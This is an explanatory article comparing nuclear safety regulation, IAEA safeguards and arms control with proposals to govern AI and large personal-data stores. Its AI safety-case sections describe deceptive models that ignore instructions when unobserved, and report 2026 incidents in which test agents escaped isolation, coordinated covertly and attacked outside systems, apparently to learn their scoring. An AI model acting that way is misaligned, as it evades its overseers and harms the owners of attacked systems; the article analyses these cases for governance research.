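# Can nuclear-style safety rules and treaties limit data collection and AI development?

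## How nuclear control works and the argument for copying it

Governments control nuclear technology through national safety law, international inspection and treaties. They built this system over roughly seventy years to let countries use the technology for electricity, medicine and farming while keeping accidents rare and limiting the number of states with nuclear weapons. Diplomats, scholars and artificial intelligence (AI) developers have proposed copying parts of it for advanced AI. A related question is whether similar controls could limit the very large collections of data that companies and states gather for many purposes and that are also used to build AI.

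### The three parts of the nuclear model

The full set of nuclear controls (the "nuclear model") has three parts. Different institutions run them, and each deals with a different danger.

Nuclear safety means preventing accidents at nuclear plants and limiting the harm they do. A broken pump, an operator's error or a flood can cause an accident without anyone intending harm. National regulators, such as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, do most of this work by licensing and inspecting plants. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, publishes safety standards, but these bind only its own operations and those it assists. Otherwise, each state decides whether to adopt them.

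Safeguards are the IAEA's checks that civilian nuclear material does not end up in weapons. A government might cheat by diversion, which means moving declared material or equipment to a forbidden use, or by building an undeclared facility, which is a site it was required to report but did not. In material accountancy, the IAEA's main method, inspectors compare a plant's books with what the state has reported, then check that the material is physically there. The IAEA likens this to a bank audit. The agency has a little over 275 inspectors for more than 1,300 facilities and other locations, and a legal duty to apply safeguards for 190 states.

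Arms control limits what nuclear-armed states may build, deploy or test. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, checked each other's compliance. Under some treaties they relied on satellites and presumably spies. Under others, each side also declared the number, types and locations of the weapons covered by the treaty and admitted the other side's inspectors. To detect banned nuclear tests, a network of 300 sensor stations picks up the acoustic waves and airborne particles that explosions produce.

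Success in one part of nuclear control does not ensure success in the others. A reactor that has never had an accident can still supply plutonium to a secret bomb programme, and an arms control treaty can hold for decades without making power plants safer.

### Fissile material and the treaty bargain

A nuclear bomb depends on a chain reaction. A neutron splits a heavy atomic nucleus, which releases energy and more neutrons, and those neutrons split further nuclei. Very few materials, called fissile materials, can sustain the reaction a bomb needs. The important ones are plutonium and highly enriched uranium, which has a high share of the isotope uranium-235. Both are hard to get. Less than one per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, and raising that share requires an enrichment plant. Plutonium forms inside reactors, and a chemical plant must separate it from the spent fuel.

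Fissile material is a good point of control because a government with a bomb design and skilled engineers still cannot build a bomb without it. Inspectors can weigh the material and measure its radiation, and dust from a building can carry traces of it long after the work has stopped. The number of activities to monitor is also manageable. Almost every country uses nuclear techniques, for example in hospitals or agriculture, but according to the IAEA only a few of these activities involve material that a state could divert to weapons. Safeguards do not cover radioactive sources that contain no uranium, plutonium or thorium.

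The legal basis for most safeguards is the 1968 *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (NPT), which divides its 191 parties into two classes. The nuclear-weapon states are the five that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. They agree not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help others acquire them. All other parties agree never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept safeguards on all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities. Exports to these states of fissile material, or of equipment specially designed to make it, are allowed only if safeguards cover the material.

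In return, the states without weapons receive two things. Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits all parties to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information. Article VI commits every party, including the five nuclear-weapon states, to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament. The bargain is lopsided because the treaty sets no date for disarmament and does not require the five to accept safeguards, although each has separately agreed to safeguards on some or all of its civilian activities. Any party may leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk.

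### How developers train an AI model

An AI model of the kind at issue is a very large mathematical function. Its behaviour depends on billions or even trillions of adjustable numbers, called model weights, which start out more or less random. During training, a program gives the model a stretch of text from the training data and has it predict what comes next. The program then measures the error and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. After many repetitions, the model predicts well and has acquired much of the knowledge and skill that went into the text. Developers usually then train the model further by rewarding answers that people rate highly or that pass an automatic check, such as program code that works.

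Each step is simple arithmetic, but training requires so much of it that developers spread the work over thousands of AI chips, which are processors built for the calculations that train and run AI models. Training compute is the total number of calculations, measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, while FLOP/s measures speed in FLOP per second. A chip that runs at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s performs about 8.6 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP in a day, so 10,000 such chips running at full speed for 100 days would perform about 8.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute, or a number of chips, above which a rule applies.

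A trained model's weights are a computer file. Anyone with a copy can run the model on far less hardware than training required, and copying the file leaves the original intact. Data can be copied in the same way, but a kilogram of plutonium can only be in one bomb at a time.

### Who has proposed copying it

The idea reached a wide public in May 2023. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, told the US Congress that a new agency should license the development of large AI models, and he also called for safety standards and audits, Quartz reported. This is close to what a national nuclear regulator does. A week later, he and co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever went further. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) said the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence, meaning AI dramatically more capable than even human-level systems.

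Altman and his colleagues proposed that any project above a threshold of capability, or of resources such as computing power, should answer to an international authority. The authority could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards, limit how widely systems were deployed, and set security requirements. Tracking computing power and energy use might make this workable. Companies could begin by following the rules voluntarily, and individual countries could then write them into law. Projects below the threshold would not need licences or audits, and national governments would decide questions such as what an AI may say. Altman and his colleagues also suggested an agreed limit on how fast AI capability may grow each year. They did not want to stop development, which they thought would require something like global surveillance and might fail even then.

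Such an agency would be stronger than the IAEA, which verifies what states do with nuclear material and recommends how to run plants safely, but cannot refuse a reactor its licence. OpenAI's proposal in effect combines the licensing power of a national regulator with the international reach of the IAEA's safeguards inspectors. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Altman again called for a body similar to the IAEA, according to Arab News' *OpenAI’s Altman says world ‘urgently’ needs AI regulation* (2026).

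Others who cite the nuclear precedent have different parts of it in mind. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, was referring to safety regulation when he told the Security Council in November 2026 that people trust nuclear energy, like aviation and medicine, because governments held the makers to account (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). Ivonne A-Baki, a candidate to succeed him, described something nearer to arms control. In an AFP interview published in Lithuanian, she compared AI with nuclear weapons and said that the United States and China had to reach an agreement on it (Lrytas, *Kandidatė į JT vadoves*, 2026). *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (Robinson and Üzümcü, 2026) cites both nuclear weapons and infectious diseases as global risks that the world has governed before.

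The proposals have met resistance, including from Rafael Grossi, the director general of the IAEA, who is sceptical of "AI governance". In an interview with the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti, *Гросси выступил против глобального контроля над искусственным интеллектом* (2026), he said it was almost impossible to take in everything going on in Russia, China and the United States, let alone govern it. He preferred to work with the leading companies towards certain minimum guarantees. A few months earlier, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *2026 UN Secretary-General Candidates Series*, he had said that international agencies do well when member states have agreed on a well-defined task. Civil aviation has such a task, but AI may not, because it touches nearly every trade.

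Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI*, argue that comparing AI to nuclear weapons distorts the debate about regulation. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, is more sympathetic to the comparison but notes that nuclear control began after the atomic bombs of 1945 had left no doubt about the danger, whereas experts still disagree about whether, when and how advanced AI will pose threats.

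### What scholars have used the comparison for

The academic literature is older than OpenAI's proposal and more varied. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 studies that draw on nuclear history, strategy or institutions to discuss AI governance. Hatz searched academic databases, preprints and the web for English-language work, read titles, abstracts and introductions, and followed up reference lists. She excluded works that discussed the analogy without engaging enough with a nuclear case or theory, made no explicit recommendation, or only proposed applying existing law to particular uses of AI, such as weapons.

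The studies fall into four problem areas. The first is the early years of a transformative technology, particularly what scientists and governments tried before and just after the first atomic bomb. The second is security and strategy between rival powers. The third is international institutions and agreements, where studies often use the IAEA as a model, though most stress its limits as much as its uses. The fourth is domestic safety regulation, where the studies are the most recent and draw lessons from nuclear power and other risky industries such as aviation. Hatz finds this last group quite optimistic that national regulators can adapt methods that already work.

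Her central finding is that the comparison can be useful even where nobody could transfer the nuclear policy itself. It supplies concepts such as mutual assured destruction, which some strategists have reworked into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". Under this arrangement, each power holds back from a bid for dominance because rivals could attack the AI infrastructure behind it. The comparison also supplies warnings, such as the one the philosopher Toby Ord draws from Soviet spying on the wartime bomb project. He concludes that an AI developer should not count on secrecy to preserve a long lead, and so should not put off safety work until the end. Ambitious proposals are also easier to discuss now because statesmen once took radical nuclear ones seriously.

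This persuasively answers critics who reject the comparison merely because AI and uranium differ, but it gives weaker support to any particular treaty. Hatz chose authors who engage closely with nuclear cases and draw recommendations from them, and such authors are likely to think that doing so is worthwhile. A warning from nuclear history can also be a reason not to copy a nuclear institution.

### The argument in seven premises

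Advocates of copying the nuclear model rarely set out their argument step by step. The full argument has seven premises. If they hold for large data collections, or for AI development that uses large amounts of computing power, then nuclear-style controls could limit that activity.

1. Experts understand the hazard well enough to show that a given plant or model is acceptably safe. A reactor operator has to explain how the plant might fail and why the remaining risk is tolerable. An AI developer would have to do the same for a model, and the keeper of a data store for the harm that a leak or misuse could cause.

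2. Some ingredient is both indispensable and controllable. For bombs it is fissile material. For AI the usual candidate is the AI chip, a physical object with a concentrated supply chain, and Hatz reports the argument that data and algorithms offer no such hold.

3. A limit on the ingredient, or on the activity, can take the form of a measurable quantity. The IAEA works with a "significant quantity", the approximate amount of nuclear material from which it assumes someone could make a bomb. A compute threshold would play this role for AI. For data the unit is less obvious.

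4. Inspectors can detect breaches in time. The IAEA describes its aim as deterrence through early detection, and detection is early only if other states can still do something about it.

5. Checking does not expose more than the parties can accept. Inspectors at a data centre might come close to trade secrets, model weights or personal records. Baker argues that this problem could shrink to a size that states managed in the nuclear case, provided that engineers first develop secure and affordable ways to inspect chips without revealing what runs on them.

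6. The main competitors prefer mutual restraint to a race. The Baruch Plan, an American proposal of 1946 to place atomic energy under international control, failed partly because the Soviet Union saw in it an attempt to lock in American dominance.

7. Someone can enforce the rules. A national regulator can withdraw a licence. Between states matters are harder, since the IAEA can inspect and report but, as Wasil notes, leaves punishment to governments and the UN Security Council.

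Each of the three parts of the nuclear model depends on some of these conditions more than others. A government that licenses plants or AI developers on its own territory needs to understand the hazard well and have power over the firms. It can act without a treaty, although foreign competition may make it reluctant. Safeguards inspectors need a material they can count, but they don't need to know whether a reactor is safe. Rivals who sign an arms control treaty have no regulator above them, so the treaty lasts only as long as each side prefers it to a race and can see that the other is complying.

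## Safety rules for nuclear plants applied to AI developers

Safety regulation depends most on the first of the seven premises, that experts can show a plant or model is acceptably safe. Engineers took several decades to learn how to do this for reactors, and their estimates are still rough.

### Defence in depth

Reactor designers assume that any single protection will sometimes fail, so they put several between the radioactive fuel and the public. The fuel is sealed in metal tubes inside a thick steel vessel, which most plants enclose in a containment building. Backup cooling systems and trained operators add layers, and evacuation plans come last. Engineers call this defence in depth. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) treats it as a way to cope with uncertainty, because if one measure fails in a way nobody foresaw, another should still prevent or limit the damage.

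Extra safety layers give their full benefit only if they fail independently. Suppose a cooling pipe breaks once in 100 years of operation, and each of two emergency cooling systems fails one time in 100. If the failures are independent, a pipe break with both systems down happens once in a million years (1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100). But if both systems draw on the same power supply, the second might fail one time in ten when the first does. The accident then happens once in 100,000 years, ten times as often, even though each system is as reliable on its own as before. At Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011, a single tsunami flooded the backup power supplies, and three reactors suffered core damage.

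### Calculating the chance of an accident

To find out whether the layers are good enough, engineers use probabilistic risk assessment. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment* describes the steps. Analysts first choose the outcome to prevent, usually damage to the fuel in the reactor core. They list the initiating events that could lead to it, such as a broken pipe, and estimate how often each one happens. An event tree then traces how the plant might respond to each event, and fault trees show which combinations of broken parts would disable a safety system. Analysts also estimate how often operators make mistakes, and they look especially hard for faults that could disable several components at once. The total is

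core damage frequency = f<sub>1</sub>p<sub>1</sub> + f<sub>2</sub>p<sub>2</sub> + f<sub>3</sub>p<sub>3</sub> + …

where each f is the yearly frequency of an initiating event and each p is the probability that the protections against it fail.

The US benchmark is one core-damage accident per 10,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). It has less legal force than many AI proposals suggest. According to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, the commissioners in 1990 called it a "very useful subsidiary benchmark" for judging rules on accident prevention. They also decided that such figures were too uncertain to serve as licensing requirements. The benchmark is subsidiary to goals that limit harm to people. For example, a nearby resident's risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 per cent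 of the risk from all other accidents.

The world has roughly 400 power reactors. At the benchmark rate of one core-damage accident per 10,000 reactor-years, they would have 0.04 accidents a year, or one every 25 years. The actual rate has been higher. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016) compares several published counts. One lists six accidents in about 15,400 reactor-years: Fermi 1 and Three Mile Island in the United States, Chernobyl in the Soviet Union, and three reactors at Fukushima. The benchmark rate would have produced about 1.5. Six accidents is about four per 10,000 reactor-years, or roughly one every six years for 400 reactors.

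How bad this record looks depends on whether the three Fukushima reactors count as three accidents or one. If accidents happened independently at the benchmark rate, the chance of six or more in that time would be about 0.5 per cent. Counting Fukushima as one accident lowers the total to four, and the chance of at least that many would be about 7 per cent.

Siu and colleagues, writing for the NRC, distrust the comparison altogether because it treats plants with different designs, sites and regulators as identical and ignores the improvements that followed each accident. They prefer estimates for individual plants. Recent estimates for 61 US reactors range from about 4 to 100 per million reactor-years, with a median of 50. The objection is fair, but the plant estimates come from models, and the US record is too short to check them. One accident in about 3,840 reactor-years is compatible with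 a true rate anywhere from 10 to 800 per million reactor-years. Where analysts have calculated the uncertainty in a single plant's estimate, it usually spans a factor of ten or more.

### Licences and the burden of proof

US law prohibits anyone from operating a commercial reactor without a licence, as the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* explains. The burden is on the company to show that its plant is safe. It can follow one of two licensing routes. The older route requires a construction permit first and an operating licence once the plant is built. The newer route settles the safety questions before construction, and the NRC then checks that the finished plant meets criteria agreed in advance. A first licence typically lasts 40 years. The NRC inspects throughout, and it can change, suspend or revoke the licence.

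The United States licensed nuclear plants before it had an independent regulator. Until 1974 the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated it. Congress then split it up and gave its regulatory role to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The president may remove NRC commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. President Trump put that independence under pressure in February 2025, when he ordered independent agencies to submit their planned rules for White House review and to consult the White House regularly on policy.

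Part of the pressure on nuclear regulation comes from the AI industry's demand for electricity. In *Fission for Algorithms* (AI Now Institute, 2025), Guerra and Khlaaf describe efforts to weaken long-established safety practices and risk thresholds so that companies can build nuclear plants faster. They add that AI companies are investing in the nuclear firms that would power their data centres, and that the resulting conflicts of interest could harm safety culture.

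Several proposals would give AI developers the same burden of proof. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposes that regulators name categories of risk and set an acceptable level for each, and that developers show they stay below it. Its illustrative levels are 1 in 100,000 for AI-enabled biological weapons, major cyberattacks and widespread loss of human control, 1 in 10,000 for misinformation that threatens democratic institutions, and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) applies the idea to a single joint project to build AI with human-level abilities in all areas. The project's technical teams would have to satisfy its board before passing each of a series of thresholds.

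Both works cite 1 in 10,000 as a figure that reactor designs must meet. A developer who had to prove compliance with a number would therefore face a stricter rule than US reactor operators do. *Affirmative safety* also gives no time period for its levels, and 1 in 100,000 per model per year is a different requirement from 1 in 100,000 for the whole industry over a decade.

Wasil and colleagues suggest three kinds of technical evidence that a developer could offer for a model's safety. The developer could test the model's behavior, including under deliberate attempts to make it misbehave. It could also examine the model's internal workings. In one test of this ability, the developer would receive a group of models, some of them secretly trained to ignore instructions when they judge that nobody is watching. All the models would give identical answers, so the developer would have to identify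 the deceptive ones from their internals alone. The third kind of evidence is mathematical proofs about the training process or the code. The safety case would also include evidence about security, safety culture and emergency plans.

None of this was ready in 2024. Wasil and colleagues wrote that current models were highly vulnerable to attack, that research on model internals had not yet produced a finding that would meaningfully strengthen a safety case, and that few formal guarantees existed for the most advanced systems. Other papers that support such rules acknowledge the problem. *Taking control* (2023) would prohibit development above a compute threshold unless the developer supplied affirmative evidence of safety, but it says experts do not know how to do this. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* expresses doubt that anyone can make a watertight case for a very advanced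 model before training it. If applied strictly, such a rule would act as a ban until the science improved.

### What an AI developer could calculate

Developers can obtain some of the numbers. For example, a developer may want to show that an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, will not break out of its test environment. The initiating event is an escape attempt. The protections are the model's training to respect limits, a monitor of its actions, the isolation of the computers, and staff who can shut it down. The developer can count attempts and pay skilled attackers to find out how often each protection fails.

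An AI developer can test a system in the same dangerous situation hundreds of thousands of times, which reactor engineers cannot do. If n independent trials produce no failure, one can be about 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate is below 3/n. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 100,000 would therefore take about 300,000 trials without a failure, which a large company could afford for short tasks.

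The result would still be less informative than the nuclear figure. The trials have to resemble real use, but Wasil and colleagues cite evidence that models can sometimes distinguish tests from real use. The scale of use also matters, because an agent that fails on one task in 100,000 and performs a million tasks a day fails about ten times a day. Results for one model may not hold for its successor, which can arrive within months, whereas a reactor runs for decades. The developer also needs the probability that a breakout would lead to a catastrophe, and it has no record from which to estimate that.

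The risk of deliberate harm is even harder to estimate. When the NRC adopted trial safety goals in 1983, it left out sabotage and the diversion of nuclear material because, according to the NRC's history, there was "no basis for measuring risk in these cases". Unlike a failing pipe, a saboteur looks for the weakest point and tries elsewhere if it holds. A terrorist who wants a model's help with a biological weapon does the same, and so might a capable agent that is trying to get past its monitors. To show that they meet the 1-in-100,000 levels for the gravest risks in *Affirmative safety*, developers would have to estimate the kind of risk that nuclear regulators declined to estimate.

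According to Hatz, Cha (2024) used the IAEA as a case study and raised two practical difficulties with applying nuclear-style rules to AI. Software is diffuse and changes quickly, which makes it harder to monitor and control than nuclear material. Private companies also dominate AI, whereas governments controlled nuclear technology in its early years.

### Early reactors and unknown risks

Supporters of licensing can reply that regulators also licensed the first reactors without knowing how likely accidents were. Afina and Lewis contrast AI with nuclear weapons, whose danger was "known" and "quantifiable" from early on, but this was not true of power plants. In 1956 the Atomic Energy Commission told Congress that public safety depended on recognising every accident that could release unsafe amounts of radioactive material, making such accidents improbable, and protecting people through containment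 and distance if one happened anyway. It gave no probabilities. Engineers designed plants to cope with a severe hypothetical accident, using pessimistic assumptions about it. A method for calculating the risk of a whole plant did not exist until 1975.

The list of possible accidents was incomplete even then. The 1975 study that introduced the method covered fire only cursorily, as Siu and colleagues recount. After a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama that same year, engineers developed detailed fire models. Around 1990, a French study found that, under some conditions, a reactor running at low power or shut down could be about as likely to suffer core damage as one at full power. Early expert guesses about how often initiating events occur were more cautious, with higher frequencies than later statistics showed.

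This history shows that a regulator can license an activity before it can calculate the risk, but not that AI is ready for the same treatment. The engineers of 1956 knew roughly how much radioactive material a reactor held, so they could put an upper limit on the harm and keep plants away from cities. Nobody can set such a limit for a highly capable model with access to the internet. A regulator could still require the nearest equivalents: strict isolation during testing, release to a few users before many, and secure storage of the model weights. The first premise therefore holds for AI only in a weaker form. Experts understand enough to require precautions, but not enough to certify that a model's chance of causing a catastrophe is below a stated number.

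### The containment failures of 2026

Isolation during testing failed publicly in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found in its August investigation that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. Agents that run on the same model share its flaws, so when one fails to stop and raise the alarm, the others are more likely to fail too.

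Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed four incidents between July and September. The company explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that it had told its models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. The models broke into real outside systems. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

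In these cases two layers failed together. Isolation should have kept the models away from real computers, and their restraint should have stopped them if isolation failed. But the models had less reason for restraint because their instructions described a simulation, and whatever caused the isolation to fail also made that description false. Multiplying the two failure rates as if they were independent would have made the test look much safer than it was.

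### Learning from failures and paying for them

US nuclear plants report operating problems to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which publishes the reports on its website. NRC staff then calculate how likely each problem was to end in core damage. They call a problem a precursor if the probability was at least one in a million, and a significant precursor if it was at least one in 1,000. From 2015 to 2024 they identified 74 precursors, the lowest total for any ten-year period since the programme began, according to the NRC. Emergency diesel generators accounted for 16 in the last three years, matching the highest number on record, so the regulator could see a weakness before it contributed to an accident.

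An AI regulator could start collecting reports now. Ortega, whose work Hatz reviews, recommends that developers decide in advance which events they will report, which makes it harder to explain away an awkward one later. The regulator could not yet tell how close a breakout had come to catastrophe, but it could find out whether misconfigured networks often cause breakouts and warn other developers.

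Nuclear operators also check one another. After Three Mile Island, the US industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which evaluates plants with the help of staff from other companies. It also gathers data on equipment failures, which the NRC uses in its risk models. Power companies often serve different regions, so they lose little if another company's staff learn how they maintain their pumps. AI developers sell similar products to the same customers, and an engineer visiting from a rival could learn techniques that help the rival catch up.

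The Convention on Nuclear Safety requires each party to have safety rules, a ban on operating without a licence, a system of inspection, and the power to enforce all three. Each party also submits a national report for the others to review at periodic meetings. The Convention does not provide for international inspections. In 2015, four years after the Fukushima accident, the parties adopted a declaration on accident prevention that reaffirmed existing principles and created no new requirements. Governments could probably agree on an AI convention of this kind sooner than on one with international inspections, but it would do little about a state that regulated its developers badly.

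Liability law gives operators a financial reason to be careful. Nuclear regimes commonly direct all claims to the plant's operator, cap the operator's liability, and require insurance or a government guarantee. Hatz reports that Trout (2024) examines these rules as precedents for AI catastrophes. Directing claims to one party means victims don't have to prove which of many suppliers was at fault. That works well for a plant with one operator, but thousands of people may run copies of a model whose weights are public, and a law would have to say whether the developer is liable for all of them. Insurers would also struggle to set a price, because there are few past claims and one flaw in a popular model could harm all its users at once. The public would bear any loss above the cap.

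### What the United States asks of AI developers

The main federal commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for all AI). On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

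These measures resemble parts of a nuclear operator's own safety organisation, not a licence, because the commitments are voluntary and a company that breaks them has no permit to lose. The companies also hire the auditors. Some of the studies Hatz reviews propose letting private auditors examine a developer's governance and security under public supervision, but reserving the most safety-critical model tests for a public body.

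Congress is considering stronger proposals, but none is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), published in Transformer, describes three, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, much as the NRC stations inspectors at nuclear plants. It would also make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to licensing because it would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

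A separate bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligent AI, so a regulator would have no such systems to license.

Choosing the Commerce Department brings back the problem Congress tried to solve in 1974, because the department exists largely to promote American business. A reactor builder needs a permit before construction begins, but approval before release comes after a company has already trained a model and tested it internally. The OpenAI and Anthropic agents broke into outside systems during testing.

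## Whether large data collections are hazardous in the way nuclear material is

The case for containing a database rests on what people might do with its contents after a leak, a sale or a change of owner, because a database can't cause harm through its own operation as a reactor or an AI agent can. Since 2008, several writers have compared stored personal data to nuclear waste, plutonium or the bomb, but they draw different conclusions about what companies and governments should do with it.

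### Where the comparison comes from

In October 2007 the British tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs, lost two unencrypted discs in the post. The discs held the names, addresses and bank details of every family claiming child benefit, about 25 million people, as the UK's data protection regulator recounts in *Loss of UK child benefit data*. Three months later Cory Doctorow, a science-fiction writer and activist, responded with a *Guardian* column (2008) titled "Personal data is as hot as nuclear waste". He wanted organisations to account for every byte of personal information as carefully as for weapons-grade material. They would have to vet and train everyone who might ever handle the data in order to contain each "heap of data plutonium for 200 years". He proposed that whoever collects the data should pay in advance for its long-term care, because otherwise the public would bear the cost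 of a leak.

In *Haunted By Data* (2015), a talk at a big-data conference, the programmer Maciej Ceglowski argued that personal data outlasts the companies that gather it, just as nuclear waste outlasts any institution that could guard it. He asked the audience to picture Richard Nixon with full access to their data centre. He advised them to avoid collecting data where possible, to avoid storing what they had to collect, and to avoid keeping for long what they had to store. He also wanted a law against keeping behavioural data, such as records of what people do online, for more than 90 days. A company could comply with such a law and still gather a great deal of data.

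James Bridle, a writer on technology, is more pessimistic. *Big Data, No Thanks* (2015) equates big data with the bomb and doubts that anyone can handle it safely in the long term. Much of it is about how the belief that more information always leads to better decisions damages thinking. It proposes no specific limit. *Data isn't the new oil* (2018), an excerpt from Bridle's book *New Dark Age*, argues that atomic power is a better comparison for data than oil because information, unlike oil, does not run out. It recommends "guardianship", an idea from anti-nuclear activism in which people take responsibility for the dangerous material they have already made and keep it in view rather than burying it.

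The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz objects mainly to the market in personal data. In *We need to stop the data economy* (2020), she calls such data a "toxic asset" and asks for a complete ban on trading it. She also wants anyone who holds it to have a duty, like a doctor's, to use it only in the interest of the person it describes. These rules would let a hospital keep a large database but would put companies that buy and sell personal records out of business.

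The proposals that most closely resemble nuclear regulation are in *Protecting Society from Radioactive Data* (2025), by Trey Herr of the Atlantic Council, a think tank. He argues that concentrating data is dangerous even before anyone misuses it, and that whoever holds the data, like a reactor operator, must act continually to prevent harm. He wants companies to delete data once it has served its purpose, and regulators to stop accepting concentration as a business purpose in itself. He also wants states to coordinate against "data havens", the way non-proliferation treaties stop fissile material from flowing to countries with lax rules.

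### The four premises and the Equifax breach

The argument for containment has four premises: harm grows as data is concentrated, the harm lasts for decades, leaks cross borders, and nobody can undo a leak. The 2017 theft of data from Equifax, one of the three big US credit bureaus, is a good test of these premises because auditors, regulators and prosecutors have all documented it. Credit bureaus compile records of people's borrowing and sell them to lenders.

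The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reconstructed the Equifax theft in *Data Protection* (2018). In March 2017 a government team warned of a flaw in some widely used web software. Equifax passed the warning on through an out-of-date mailing list, so the staff who should have fixed the flaw never saw it. On 13 May attackers got in through a website where consumers dispute errors in their credit reports. They found unencrypted usernames and passwords, which they used to get from three databases into 48 more. They ran about 9,000 queries and removed the results in small encrypted pieces. Equifax had a device to inspect such traffic, but a digital certificate had expired about ten months before the breach, and the device had let encrypted traffic through uninspected ever since. Staff noticed the intrusion after 76 days, when they renewed the certificate.

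**Concentration.** One break-in exposed about 147.9 million people in the United States, according to the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) in *Equifax Limited* (2023). This supports the premise that harm grows with concentration, but not Herr's stronger claim that the risk grows exponentially. If a store of 150 million records has a 1 per cent chance of leaking each year, the average loss is 1.5 million records a year. Splitting it into 150 stores of a million records, each with the same 1 per cent chance, leaves that average unchanged but makes losing all 150 million at once far less likely, provided the stores don't share a weakness.

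Risk could still grow faster than the amount of data stored. A larger store attracts more capable attackers, and records reveal more when combined. In *Peak Indifference* (2016), Doctorow describes pieces of information that are harmless individually but disastrous in aggregate. There is one way to pair two databases and 1,275 ways to pair 51, although most pairs would reveal nothing new. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of databases, which is slower than exponential growth. The Equifax attackers reached all 51 databases because the company had not isolated them from one another. Better internal barriers would have reduced the loss without deleting any records, so a cap on the total data a company holds would address only part of the hazard.

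**Duration.** A date of birth never changes, and Americans rarely get a new social security number. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) says victims can get free help with identity theft under the US settlement until January 2029. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau says those eligible could also claim at least ten years of credit monitoring under the settlement. Negotiators chose these periods, so they are weak evidence of how long the harm lasts, but they show that officials expected it to last for years.

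Herr says data has a half-life, because its value falls while it can still cause harm. The comparison is loose, because radioactive atoms decay at a fixed rate, whereas a stolen password becomes useless once its owner changes it. Data can also become more dangerous with age. Ceglowski imagines a gay blogger in Moscow who starts a private online diary in 2004. A Russian company buys the site in 2007, and a few years later the state adopts homophobia as its ideology.

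The breach also exposed the data of 13.8 million people in the UK, which Equifax's British subsidiary had sent to its parent company's servers in the United States for processing. *Financial watchdog fines Equifax Ltd £11 million* reports that the FCA fined the subsidiary £11,164,400. The US Department of Justice later charged four members of the Chinese military with the theft, alleging that they routed their traffic through about 34 servers in nearly 20 countries and copied the data to computers outside the United States. Unlike radioactive fallout, which also crosses borders, copied data does not thin out as it spreads.

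**Irreversibility.** Equifax cannot recover the stolen data in any useful sense, because nobody can prove that every copy is gone. The harm is easier to limit, since a thief could do less with the records if lenders demanded better proof of identity. Commenters on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog post *Data as Pollution* (2008) argued that the underlying fault lies with banks that accept an address or a nine-digit number as proof. Stricter identity checks would not help a person whose medical history had leaked.

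The extent of the harm from the theft is uncertain. Seventeen months after Equifax announced the breach, Threatpost reported that investigators had not found the data on criminal markets. According to The Block, Equifax's security chief said there was no indication that anyone had disclosed the data, used it or offered it for sale. That would fit a theft by a state, which might secretly use the data for espionage. The case is therefore strong evidence that one failure can expose the data of a large part of a country's population, but much weaker evidence of what happens to those people afterwards.

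### How data differs from plutonium

Inspectors look for missing plutonium by subtraction:

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

An inventory at Equifax would have found nothing missing, because the thieves copied the data and left the originals. A reader of Schneier's post had raised this objection to Doctorow's accounting proposal in 2008. Equifax worked out what had been copied by rerunning the attackers' queries on a separate system, which was possible because logs of their commands had survived. The result was still uncertain. The company first estimated that 143 million US consumers were affected, and later raised that number. The Government Accountability Office reported nearly a million people affected outside the United States, far fewer than the FCA later counted in the UK alone.

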